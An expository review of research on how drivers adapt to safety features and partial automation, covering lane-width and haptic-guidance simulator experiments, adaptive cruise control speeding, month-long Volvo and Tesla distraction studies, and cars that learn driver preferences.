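A homeostasis theory says that drivers hold some quantity constant by adjusting their speed. That quantity should therefore stay the same when drivers can choose their speed and change when they cannot. Each of the three older experiments tested only one of these predictions. Taylor tested the first, as did van Winsum and Godthelp, and Fuller's group tested the second. In 2018, Melman and colleagues tested both predictions for all three quantities in a single experiment.

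Twenty-four people, mostly university students, drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a single lane between rows of cones. The lane was 3.6, 2.8, 2.4 or 2.0 metres wide, with 6 kilometres of road at each width. Everyone drove the route three times, once at a fixed 90 km/h, once at a fixed 130 km/h and once at a speed they chose. The researchers recorded skin conductance as a sign of perceived risk, calculated the time to line crossing, and counted steering reversals, defined as changes in steering direction of more than 2 degrees. Every 20 seconds a beep prompted the driver to rate the effort of driving from 0 to 10. The researchers asked about effort rather than difficulty because drivers in a pilot test had taken "difficult" to refer to the width of the lane.

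To compare such different measures, they used a statistic of agreement that equals 1 if every driver's results put the conditions in the same order, and 0 if there is no consistent order. They combined these values into a score:

score = average agreement at fixed speeds − agreement at freely chosen speeds

The average covers the effect of lane width at 90 km/h, the effect of lane width at 130 km/h, and the difference between those two speeds. A quantity that drivers regulate perfectly would score 1, and random numbers would score about 0.

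When drivers could choose their speed, they adapted it considerably to lane width, averaging 92 km/h in the narrowest lane and 148 km/h in the widest. The table gives the average of each measure in the narrowest and widest lanes.

| Measure | Fixed at 90 km/h, narrowest to widest | Free speed, narrowest to widest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance (microsiemens) | 7.9 to 7.8 | 7.4 to 7.7 | 0.01 |
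| Reported effort (0–10) | 6.7 to 0.9 | 7.0 to 2.3 | 0.06 |
| Median time to line crossing (seconds) | 1.2 to 4.9 | 1.2 to 3.0 | 0.17 |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.78 to 0.41 | 0.79 to 0.61 | 0.43 |

None of the three theories was well supported. Skin conductance stayed constant, but it did so even when drivers could not adjust their speed, as Taylor had acknowledged it might. Effort and time to line crossing responded strongly to lane width, but drivers did not hold them constant. To keep time to line crossing the same in the widest lane as in the narrowest, they would have had to drive at 350 to 800 km/h.

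Of the three theories, safety margins came closest to fitting the results, but the test was arguably unfair to satisficing. Drivers who want a margin that is good enough can let it grow when the road is easy, so a three-second margin in a wide lane does not contradict satisficing. The skin conductance result is also weak evidence against Wilde's theory, because nobody can get hurt in a simulator and turning the wheel may have disturbed the electrodes on the drivers' hands.

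Steering reversals had the highest score, although 0.43 is still far from 1. Based on this result, Melman and colleagues suggest that drivers may regulate how busy they are at the wheel, which was not one of the three hypotheses they had set out to test. They also warn against adding more and more factors to make the older theories fit, since a model that is complicated enough can fit almost any data.

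Drivers gave up a little over half of the extra margin in the widest lane by driving faster. In the narrowest lane they chose almost exactly 90 km/h. Had they kept to that speed in the widest lane, their median time to line crossing would have risen by about 3.7 seconds. At the speeds they chose, it rose by 1.7 seconds.

### Speeding with steering support

Steering assistance should affect drivers in much the same way as a wider lane. Most earlier experiments on haptic guidance fixed the car's speed, so drivers could not adapt by changing it. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) let drivers choose their own speed in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*.

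They had 24 people drive 13.9 kilometres along a curving lane 2.2 metres wide, which left 20 centimetres on each side of the car. Cones lined the road, and a red dot appeared on the screen whenever the car hit one. There was no other traffic. The researchers asked participants to drive as they normally would and to hit as few cones as possible, and refused to answer questions about speed. Each person drove under four conditions, in varying order:

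- *No guidance.* The driver steered alone.
- *Continuous guidance.* The system predicted where the car would be 0.7 seconds later and applied torque to the wheel, in proportion to the predicted errors in position and direction.
- *Fading guidance.* This was the same up to 125 km/h. Between 125 and 130 km/h, the system multiplied the torque by (130 − speed) / 5, so that at 127 km/h it gave 60 per cent of the usual support and from 130 km/h it gave none.
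- *Edge guidance.* The system applied torque only when it predicted that the car would be more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, and stopped once the predicted error fell below 10 centimetres.

Before each condition with guidance, drivers practised for about six minutes and made sure they had felt how the system worked. For the fading guidance, this meant driving above 130 km/h at least once.

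| | No guidance | Continuous | Fading | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Median time to line crossing (seconds) | 1.32 | 1.89 | 2.09 | 1.36 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

Drivers went about 7 km/h faster with continuous guidance than without it. The higher speed reduced the benefit of the guidance, but drivers still spent half as much time outside the lane and had larger safety margins. In 2020, Melman and colleagues wrote that speeding negated the benefits, which is a stronger claim than these measurements support.

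The extra speed matters most when the guidance stops working or meets a situation it cannot handle. A faster driver has less time to respond, and any collision is more severe. The researchers illustrated this by ending the route with a sharp bend that the car could not take at much more than 125 km/h. The two largest steering errors there, of 1.4 and 0.6 metres, both came from people with continuous guidance, one of whom had entered the bend at 135 km/h. However, average lane-keeping in the bend did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so these two cases do not show a general effect.

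The fading guidance removed almost all of the extra speed while keeping the benefits. It makes driving feel easier only up to a certain speed, so a driver who speeds up in response loses that ease. Melman and colleagues compare this to Wilde's argument that engineers make crashes more survivable with airbags and also make dangerous driving more unpleasant with speed bumps.

Drivers rarely experienced the fading. They spent about 95 per cent of the time below 125 km/h, where the fading and continuous systems were identical, and 14 of the 24 never exceeded that speed in the measured run. They must have held back largely because of what they had learned in practice about going faster. The experiment could not determine whether they were aware of this. The threshold came from pilot tests and was not a legal speed limit, so it is still unknown whether the same method would keep drivers to 100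 km/h on a road where they want to do 120.

The evidence for edge guidance is less clear. Drivers with it were neither significantly faster than drivers without guidance nor significantly slower than drivers with continuous guidance. It gave no support 84 per cent of the time, so drivers had less to adapt to, but it did little to reduce workload or increase the typical safety margin.

These results also count against the idea that drivers regulate how busy they are at the wheel. Continuous guidance cut drivers' steering reversals from 0.73 to 0.51 per second, even though they drove faster. If they had been trying to keep that rate constant, they should have sped up considerably more.

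The participants spent about 13 minutes with each system, whereas field studies follow drivers for weeks. In an earlier study, Mars and colleagues compared 12 people who had haptic guidance with 12 who did not, and found no significant difference in speed. The study may have been too small to detect one, since people's preferred speeds vary a great deal. They did find that people drove faster as they gained experience, so the effect in everyday use could be larger than 7 km/h.

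### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control raises a different problem for these theories because it controls the speed that drivers would otherwise adjust. Drivers can still choose a higher set speed or use the spare effort for something else.

In a 2004 test-track study, Rudin-Brown and Parker had 18 experienced drivers follow another car, so they could not go faster. With adaptive cruise control, the drivers completed more of a secondary task but responded more slowly to hazards. Their trust in the system rose with use, and a simulated failure did not reduce it. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, compare this with studies that found different results. One found no significant change in speed or following distance, and another found slower reactions in critical situations but no increase in secondary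 tasks.

Part of the disagreement about speed may come from how researchers define speeding. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), 29 people drove a simulated route six times and switched adaptive cruise control on and off as they wished. Across traffic conditions, they stayed within the speed limit for 92 to 95 per cent of the time with the system off and 39 to 77 per cent with it on, which would suggest strong compensation. With a margin of 5 per cent above the limit, the figures were 96 to 98 per cent with the system off and 98 to nearly 100 per cent with it on. The system sometimes drifted slightly above its set speed, and some drivers may have set it slightly too high. Drivers also preferred to use it on the motorway, so the figures with the system on and off cover different mixes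 of driving.

On real roads the excess is larger. *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering* covers 40 drivers over about four weeks. The probability of speeding was 95 per cent with adaptive cruise control and 77 per cent in manual driving. Those who sped exceeded the limit by only slightly more with the system, an average of 7.0 mph compared with 6.1 mph without it. Both averages are more than 5 per cent of any American speed limit, so allowing a small tolerance would not eliminate this speeding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which took part in the research, notes in *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) that many drivers set the system to a speed above the limit.

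Interviews can suggest why drivers change their driving when the car assists, which recordings of speed cannot. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers about the assistance systems in their cars. One said they usually drove 10 km/h below the limit but set the cruise control at the limit. Another switched it on when tired, expecting it to react sooner than a tired driver would. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interpret such behaviour as a response to an easier task rather than as thrill-seeking, which fits Fuller's theory better than Wilde's. Interviews cannot establish how common these motives are.

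### How much of the benefit do drivers give up?

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis holds that people always return to the level of risk they are willing to accept. He concluded that safety equipment cannot lower the accident rate for long, and that only measures that make people want less risk can do so. Critics reply that safety equipment has often reduced crashes. A defender can answer that the level of risk people accept must have fallen at the same time, but unless someone measures that level separately, no evidence could disprove the theory.

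Drivers respond to the risk they perceive, not the real risk, so the feedback loop does not necessarily lead them to compensate fully for a safer system. Suppose, for simplicity, that perceived and real risk are both proportional to speed, and that a new system cuts the real risk at any given speed by 30 per cent. If drivers do not notice the change, they drive at the same speed and get the whole safety benefit. If it feels like a 10 per cent cut, they drive 11 per cent faster, and the real risk is still 22 per cent lower than before. If they perceive the full 30 per cent, they drive 43 per cent faster and the benefit disappears. If it feels like a 50 per cent cut, they double their speed and face a higher real risk than without the system.

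Drivers compensate fully only if they judge the benefit accurately and are free to use all of it, but traffic, speed limits and fear of fines often prevent them from going faster. Most of the evidence points to partial compensation. People drive faster on lit roads than on unlit ones, which offsets part of the benefit of seeing better. Telematics Wire's *IIHS study finds drivers significantly more likely to speed* reports that drivers speed more with adaptive cruise control, yet insurance claims indicate that the system may lower crash risk.

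The example also suggests that drivers should adapt most to systems whose help they can notice. In their 2017 paper, Melman and colleagues cite evidence that drivers adapt more to night-vision displays than to electronic stability control, which works unseen. Haptic guidance is easy to notice because drivers feel it in their hands all the time.

Automatic emergency braking gives drivers little reason to change their habits, because it stops the car when a crash is imminent and does nothing in ordinary driving. Cars with it hit the vehicle ahead less often than cars without it. But drivers who know they have the system can still adapt to it, even if they seldom feel it work. One of the Australian interviewees said that her husband usually drove at 120 km/h on rural roads with a limit of 100 because he expected the collision alarm and automatic braking to intervene.

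## What drivers learn over weeks with partial automation

Drivers in the haptic guidance experiment sped up within minutes, but habits such as glancing at a phone take longer to form. To study these habits, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and AgeLab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lent people cars for a month and filmed them driving, using Volvos in one study and Teslas in another. Neither study tested whether the software responded to its driver over time, so both provide evidence about human adaptation, not co-adaptation.

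### Four weeks in a Volvo

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 adults from the Boston area who drove a 2017 Volvo S90 in place of their own cars. Its Pilot Assist system combined adaptive cruise control with continuous steering towards the centre of the lane. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car warned them if a torque sensor detected no hands for too long.

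Analysts marked where the video showed drivers distracted, meaning doing tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. They also marked where drivers had both hands off the wheel. They analysed only driving on motorways and similar roads at speeds above 25 mph, which left 139 hours.

Volvo's software changed twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A (10 people) drove before either update, group B (10) between the two, and group C (9) after both.

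The results are odds ratios. If drivers are distracted for a share p of the time, the odds of distraction are p / (1 − p). With Pilot Assist on, group A was distracted 5.7 per cent of the time in the first half of the month (odds of 0.06) and 18.8 per cent in the second half (odds of 0.23), a ratio of 3.8. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for repeated observations of the same people, gives a ratio of 3.3. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant ratio.

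| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second half | 1.6, 1.0 | 2.4, 0.6 | 18.0, 7.9 |
| Time distracted in manual driving | 12.1% to 16.8% | 12.8% to 9.6% | 15.2% to 18.7% |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist | 5.7% to 18.8% | 7.4% to 24.7% | 31.8% to 33.7% |
| *Odds ratios for distraction* | | | |
| Pilot Assist, second half against first | 3.3 | 4.4* | 0.9 |
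| Pilot Assist against manual, first half | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.3* |
| Pilot Assist against manual, second half | 1.2 | 3.3* | 1.3 |
| *Odds ratios for both hands off the wheel* | | | |
| Pilot Assist, second half against first | 9.6* | – | 1.2 |
| Pilot Assist against manual, first half | 3.8* | – | 11.3* |
| Pilot Assist against manual, second half | 17.4* | – | 8.4* |

Group B has no hands-off ratios because its drivers almost never let go of the wheel.

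Groups A and B started the month less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and ended the month more distracted with it. One would expect this if drivers came to trust the system, although group A's overall rise in distraction could be due to chance. Group A's clearest change was in hands-off driving. Group C did not change in this way. From the beginning, its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice the share in manual driving.

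Some of the large ratios are based on very little driving. In the second half of the month, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined 0.6 hours and were distracted for about 9 minutes of that. Nearly all of the distracted time was spent on eating, grooming and similar tasks, so one or two drivers eating breakfast on the way to work could account for most of the increase. Group A's hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from about half a minute to just under four minutes.

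The mix of people using the system may also have changed. Reagan and colleagues suspect that some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then decided not to use it. If so, the later data come mostly from drivers who trusted it, and average distraction would rise even if no individual driver became more distracted.

The size of the hands-off effect also depends on the comparison. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, which describes an earlier analysis of group A, reports that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In the 2024 paper, the increase over the month is about tenfold, and the ratio of 17 is between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second half.

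### Two updates in the middle of the study

Volvo dealers installed the updates during routine servicing in June 2017 and July 2018. The researchers had not requested the updates and received little documentation, so after the first one a researcher drove a familiar 60-mile route to see what had changed. Pilot Assist now steered almost continuously. It had previously dropped out in tunnels, in sharp curves and where lane markings were poor. The second update made the hands-on-wheel warning stronger, with an icon that turned from amber to red and tones that repeated and then pulsed.

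Group C's hands-off spells averaged about 4 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for group A in the second half of the month. Volvo's representatives thought the shorter spells were consistent with what the updates were meant to do. The stronger warning may have kept these spells short, and smoother steering may have made group C complacent from the start, but neither conclusion is established.

However, the researchers also changed the training and the recruitment rule for group C. They trained groups A and B with Volvo's own material, which stressed the system's limits, but they told group C about the system's benefits and demonstrated it before the drivers tried it. They selected groups A and B for commuting five days a week, with at least 30 minutes of highway each way, whereas group C had to drive at least 100 highway miles a week. Group C had 74 hours of recorded driving, compared with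 36 for group A and 29 for group B. Everyone who had the second update also had the new training and met the new recruitment rule, so no statistical adjustment can separate their effects. To isolate an update's effect, researchers would have to assign the old and new software at random to similar drivers over the same months.

Groups A and B are easier to compare, because they were recruited and trained in the same way and differed mainly in the first update. Distraction changed over time in much the same way in both groups. This suggests that the first update had no large effect, but with ten drivers in each group and so few hours of use, the study could have missed a moderate one.

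Practice may explain part of group C's behaviour. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people who drive a great deal on roads where the system works well may become distracted sooner. In the first two weeks, the average driver in group C used Pilot Assist for two hours, compared with about 10 minutes in group A. Group C could have changed in the same way within days, and a comparison of two-week periods would have missed it.

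### Learning the timing of a reminder

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at what drivers learn. The researchers lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Over the month, the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot engaged and triggered 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles.

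Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring torque on the steering wheel. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention. If it detected no torque for some time, the central screen showed a small icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a request to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car sounded a tone. More tones followed, then the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Some warning sequences escalated faster.

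Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders rose by 26 per cent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated fell by 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5. Only 72 reminders escalated in the whole month, so the fall is based on few events.

A timed reminder can produce this pattern in the following way:

1. The driver takes her hands off the wheel and a timer starts. Where she is looking makes no difference to it.
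2. The reminder appears, she nudges the wheel, and it disappears. The nudge works even if she is reading a message, while watching the road without touching the wheel does not work. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because an action becomes more frequent when it ends something unpleasant.
3. She sometimes waits too long and gets the tones or a lockout. She learns how much time she has, and starts to respond before the warning escalates.
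4. She no longer needs to judge for herself when to return to the wheel, because the car will prompt her. She lets go again as soon as the reminder has gone.

The recordings fit these steps. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of reminders in the first week and 43 per cent in the fourth. When they let go after a reminder, they did so about a second sooner by the end of the month. They ended two thirds of all reminders by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee, and another 14 per cent by turning a small dial on the wheel. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts overall.

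The reminder was also a poor signal of inattention. In about half of the cases that analysts could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver who gets reminders while holding the wheel has good reason to treat them as a prompt to nudge it. The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road because it appeared on the central screen. They looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before an ordinary reminder and 56 per cent of the time during it.

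### What the reminders cannot show about attention

Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only during each reminder and in the 10 seconds before and after it. A driver who daydreamed while keeping enough torque on the wheel would trigger no reminder, so the daydreaming would not appear in the data. The study also had no comparison with manual driving. It is therefore good evidence that drivers learned how the reminders worked, but much weaker evidence that they paid less attention over whole trips.

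Even around the reminders, the change in where drivers looked is hard to interpret. By the fourth week, they spent 9 percentage points more of the time looking down or over their shoulders, but 8 points less looking at the central screen. These changes almost cancel out, so the time spent looking at the road can hardly have changed. The analysts also lacked usable gaze data for about a third of ordinary reminders and 42 of the 72 that escalated, because of sunglasses, darkness and other problems. However, drivers spent 9 points more of the time on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, eating or talking to a passenger.

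The evidence that drivers learned to respond faster is also mixed. Ordinary reminders were about 0.4 seconds shorter in the fourth week than in the first, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put a hand back in both weeks.

The participants were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Tesla also released several software versions during the study period, and the researchers did not examine their effects. A month is too short to tell whether the participants' habits had settled.

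### What long-term users report

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers who had used Autopilot for more than two years on average. They recruited the drivers through online Tesla communities, and 91 per cent were men. Most also had access to FSD Beta, an early Level 2 system for city streets, which Tesla offered first to selected owners and to drivers with high safety scores. Such enthusiasts may be more willing than other drivers to test a system's limits, so the interviews show what kinds of misuse occur but not how common each kind is.

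Forty-six interviewees described failing to monitor the road with Autopilot engaged, 48 used it on roads it was not designed for, and 15 described mind wandering or nodding off. One had gone 44 miles without looking up. Twenty-one reported driving hands-free for longer than the system allowed, and some had fixed weights to the steering wheel to imitate a hand. One attached a tungsten bar with Velcro, and another used stacks of pennies after working out how much weight would register on the sensor without switching off Autopilot's steering.

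Fixing a weight to the wheel is a deliberate violation, but the sensor also affected drivers who were trying to comply. Some kept only one hand on the wheel because two could apply enough torque to disengage the system by accident. This made following Tesla's instruction to keep their hands on the wheel at all times less convenient than resting one hand at the bottom of the rim.

Drivers of brands other than Tesla also misuse partial automation. In an IIHS survey of regular users, 53 per cent of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42 per cent of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving (*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). The differences could come from how the systems are designed, how companies market them, or who buys each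 car.

### Do drivers become better supervisors?

The interviews contain some evidence that experience could also teach drivers when a system needs watching. Drivers who let their attention slip with Autopilot reported gripping the wheel and watching constantly with FSD Beta. One counted 43 disengagements in an 11-mile round trip. Another trusted Autopilot too much at first, then hit debris on the road and realised that he could not act like a passenger.

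The same learning process could produce both the vigilance and the complacency, if drivers watch a system as closely as its recent mistakes seem to require. This works well while mistakes are frequent. But if a system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles, the driver learns from most trips that watching was unnecessary, and she is least prepared when the error comes.

Recordings of takeovers provide further evidence that drivers supervise the system. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and studied 6,206 in which the driver was only keeping to a lane or following another car. In 66 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, partly because drivers often switch the system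 off by pressing the brake. Stronger evidence is that drivers were more likely to take over when their car was closing on the one ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests that many of them were watching.

Taking over did not end the danger at once. Time to collision is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases where the gap was still closing when the system disengaged, and in 78.5 per cent of them the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. These results do not show that the drivers made matters worse, since nobody knows what the automation would have done had it stayed engaged.

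The data come from volunteers and the researchers' own drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can control a car or record the car's factory system. A few people contributed far more than others. The study had no video of the drivers and did not track how they changed with experience. The data also include only takeovers that happened, and not cases where a driver should have taken over but didn't, so they cannot show how often supervision fails.

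Some studies that followed drivers over time found no decline in attention. Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, gave Dutch drivers a Tesla or BMW for a month of manual driving and then let them use the automation for about two months. The drivers used Level 2 automation mainly on highways, and less than 8 per cent of the time on roads with limits below 70 km/h. Among the 10 drivers with usable data, head movements did not change over the first 12 weeks with automation, but head movement is a crude measure of attention. The researchers tried to infer from it where drivers were looking and found the results too inaccurate to use.

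Once drivers could choose when to use automation, their head movements during manual driving differed from those in the manual baseline month. Drivers may switch the automation off when traffic demands more attention. If so, comparisons in other studies, such as the Volvo study's between Pilot Assist and manual driving, partly reflect when drivers chose to use each.

Stapel and colleagues describe a larger study by Russell and others, in which 120 people drove cars with Level 2 systems for four weeks. The drivers did other things 60 per cent of the time and looked away from the road equally often, whether or not the automation was on. Their reaction times to requests to hold the wheel did not change over the month, but in the first week some drivers deliberately ignored the requests to see what the car would do.

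More recently, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) reported contrasting results in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* They combined four sets of recordings and found that drivers took up other tasks more often when Level 2 systems were active than when the same systems were available but switched off. Drivers new to Level 2 took longer over tasks on the centre console and instrument panel than experienced users did. Experienced users may have learned to keep such tasks short, or may have known the menus better.

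Taken together, these studies support the claim that some drivers become more distracted within weeks, but not that most do.

### From distraction to crashes

More distraction does not necessarily mean more crashes, because the automation may protect a distracted driver. Suppose that a minute of attentive driving carries one unit of crash risk and a minute of distracted driving carries three. Group C in the Volvo study spent about 15 per cent of its manual driving distracted in the first two weeks, and 32 per cent of its driving with Pilot Assist. The average risks would be:

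manual driving = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.30

Pilot Assist, if it gives no protection = 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 3 = 1.64

The extra distraction would then raise the risk by 26 per cent. But if Pilot Assist halved the risk of a distracted minute to 1.5, the average risk would be 1.16, lower than in manual driving. The average would match manual driving if the system cut the risk of a distracted minute by about a third. These risk values are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Reagan and colleagues expect that a distracting task should be less dangerous with the system's support, other things being equal, but say nobody has demonstrated this.

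The Tesla drivers' new habits could even have reduced their risk, because the drivers replaced long lapses in attention with shorter, less dangerous ones. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that short lapses may become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use.

Crashes are rare, and neither month-long study covered enough miles to show whether partial automation affects them. The Volvo data cover about 8,600 miles and the Tesla data about 12,000. National statistics have not been much more informative. Reagan and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 4 per cent of registered vehicles in the United States had both adaptive cruise control and lane centring in 2022, so even a substantial effect on crashes would have been hard to detect. Insurance claims data for adaptive cruise control are favourable,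 but they may not apply to systems that also steer.

The evidence of harm comes from individual cases and experiments. US federal investigators found that inattention played a major part in several fatal crashes of cars with partial automation. These crashes show that the danger is real, but they are not enough to estimate its rate, because investigators do not choose crashes at random. In an experiment by Schwarz and others, described by Reagan and colleagues, drivers using partial automation took up other tasks and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to watch for one.

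## How the automation changes after it is sold

Volvo's two updates changed the car while its drivers were still getting used to it. Updates are only one way automation changes after it is sold. The table distinguishes four ways by how quickly they take effect and who decides what the car will do.

| Route | Time | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control authority that varies within a drive | Seconds | Engineers write the rule in advance, and the driver's actions trigger it | Steering support that fades above a certain speed |
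| Personalisation | Days or weeks | An algorithm, using one driver's behaviour | A following distance that moves towards the owner's own |
| Retraining on data from many drivers | Weeks or months | Engineers choose the data and the goal, and the training process settles the details | A new network trained on difficult scenes from customers' cars |
| Software updates and recalls | Months | The manufacturer, sometimes under pressure from a regulator | Stricter attention warnings |

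A car can vary its authority within a drive by following a fixed rule, without learning anything. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's undated case to European regulators, describes driver monitoring that works this way. Warnings escalate while the driver is inattentive, and if she ignores a final demand to take over, the car slows to a stop. The driver can learn this rule because it stays the same from one trip to the next, whereas personalisation changes the rule itself.

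Software updates and retraining overlap, because retrained software usually reaches the car as an update. Engineers can exactly describe a change they program directly, such as a louder warning, but they may not know everything that is different in a retrained network, because they did not write its new behaviour line by line.

### Updating from inside and outside the car

Calvert and colleagues sort changes by where they come from and whether anyone makes them deliberately. In *implicit proximal updating*, the driver or the automation learns from events on the road. For example, after the car ahead brakes hard and nearly causes a collision, the driver or the software keeps a longer gap. In *explicit distal updating*, somebody outside the car deliberately changes the software or the driver's knowledge. Designers do this by updating the software, and authorities can do it by requiring training.

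In one of their examples, Tesla changed its software in late 2020 so that games on the central screen would run while the car was moving. The games were meant for passengers, but drivers could play them too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, began an investigation about a year later, and within a week or so Tesla locked the games in moving cars. Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and web pages while moving, reported itself to NHTSA and recalled the cars. Both companies made explicit distal updates, but Tesla acted only after press coverage and an official investigation.

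Calvert and colleagues present both kinds of updating as ways to increase meaningful human control, but neither guarantees an increase. The Tesla drivers who learned how long they could ignore a reminder were updating implicitly, and their supervision probably did not improve. Tesla's explicit update to allow games in moving cars gave drivers a new distraction. Retraining on data from many drivers is hard to classify as implicit or explicit, because engineers decide to retrain but drivers supply the examples without intending to.

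### Inferring what a driver wants

The simplest way to personalise a car is behavioural cloning, in which software learns to reproduce what the driver did in each recorded situation. Muzahid, Zhao and Wang warn in *Survey on Human-Vehicle Interactions and AI Collaboration for Optimal Decision-Making* (2024) that the software can overfit, which means it matches the recorded trips closely but does badly in new situations.

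Another approach is to estimate the driver's *cost function*, a formula that scores how undesirable each possible manoeuvre is. The car can then apply the formula on roads where it has never observed her. Inferring such a formula from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, which Melman and colleagues list among the standard ways to model drivers.

A simplified version for the gap to the car ahead, measured in seconds, might use this cost function:

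cost = a × (1 / gap) + b × gap

The first term penalises driving too close, and the second penalises staying too far behind. The weights a and b represent how much the driver minds each. The combined penalty is lowest when the gap equals the square root of a/b, so with starting weights of a = 4 and b = 1, the software plans a gap of 2 seconds.

Now suppose the driver finds this too close, brakes lightly and settles at 2.5 seconds. The algorithm takes in the planned gap and her corrected gap, and works out both features, 1 / gap and gap, for each. It then adjusts each weight:

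new weight = old weight + rate × (feature in the plan − feature in the driver's version)

If the driver's version contains less of something than the plan did, she presumably minds it more than its weight implied, so the software raises the weight. With a rate of 0.2, a rises from 4 to 4.02 and b falls from 1 to 0.9. The software now plans a gap of 2.11 seconds. If she corrects it to 2.5 again the next two times, the planned gap grows to 2.21 and then 2.30 seconds. Once the plan matches what she does, the difference is zero and the weights stop changing. The car then uses this pair of weights, which describes this driver, to plan her next trip.

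Practical versions use more features, such as jerkiness and distance from the lane markings. They also allow for imprecise driving by treating better-scoring manoeuvres as more probable rather than certain.

### When a driver stops correcting

If the driver does nothing, the car carries out its own plan, so the plan and the "driver's version" are identical and the rule above does not change the weights. This does little harm if the software treats a missing correction as no information. But uncorrected driving is far more common than corrections, so a designer who wants the software to learn quickly has a reason to count it as evidence too.

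Suppose the car keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds, and the software compares two hypotheses: the gap suits the driver, or she would like a longer one. The designers assume that an attentive driver leaves the gap alone 95 per cent of the time if it suits her and 40 per cent of the time if it does not. The software starts with even odds, and the driver makes no correction on five occasions:

odds that the gap suits her = (0.95 / 0.40)⁵ ≈ 76 to 1

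The software now puts the probability that she approves at 99 per cent. But if she was watching the road only a fifth of the time, and never corrects a gap she has not seen, the two percentages should have been 99 and 88. The probability that she approves is then 64 per cent, or odds of 1.8 to 1. If she never looked up, the five occasions are no evidence of what she wants, and the probability should have stayed at 50 per cent.

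These figures are invented, but the bias does not depend on them. A driver who has stopped correcting the software looks the same in the data as one who is satisfied, so the software will overestimate satisfaction most among the drivers who supervise it least. If it then takes on more of the driving, they have even less reason to watch the road.

Attentive drivers can also give the software misleading feedback. If drivers satisfice (settle for what is good enough), as Melman and colleagues believe, a driver may accept a gap that she would never choose herself. If she doesn't correct it, the software may treat the gap as her preference when she only tolerates it.

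To tell approval from inattention, the software needs a separate measure of whether the driver was watching, and a better one than torque on the steering wheel.

### Which cars learn from their owners

In 2023, Calvert and colleagues wrote that carmakers already used machine learning extensively to detect objects, but that cars that learn to control their own motion fully were still very far off. Personalising a single function is much easier, and some cars on the road already do it. In 2019, Hyundai Motor Group announced an adaptive cruise control that learns on board from the owner's following distance, acceleration and speed of response, and it introduced the system in the Genesis GV80. The company said it had programmed the system not to learn unsafe habits.

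Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the successor to the FSD Beta that Nordhoff's interviewees used, appears to change only through updates. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7* (2026), a third-party copy of Tesla's release notes from June 2026, describes a network that the company trained partly on difficult traffic lights and unusual objects recorded by customers' cars. It mentions no retraining for individual owners. For most other makes, there is too little public evidence to tell whether any onboard system learns from the driver.

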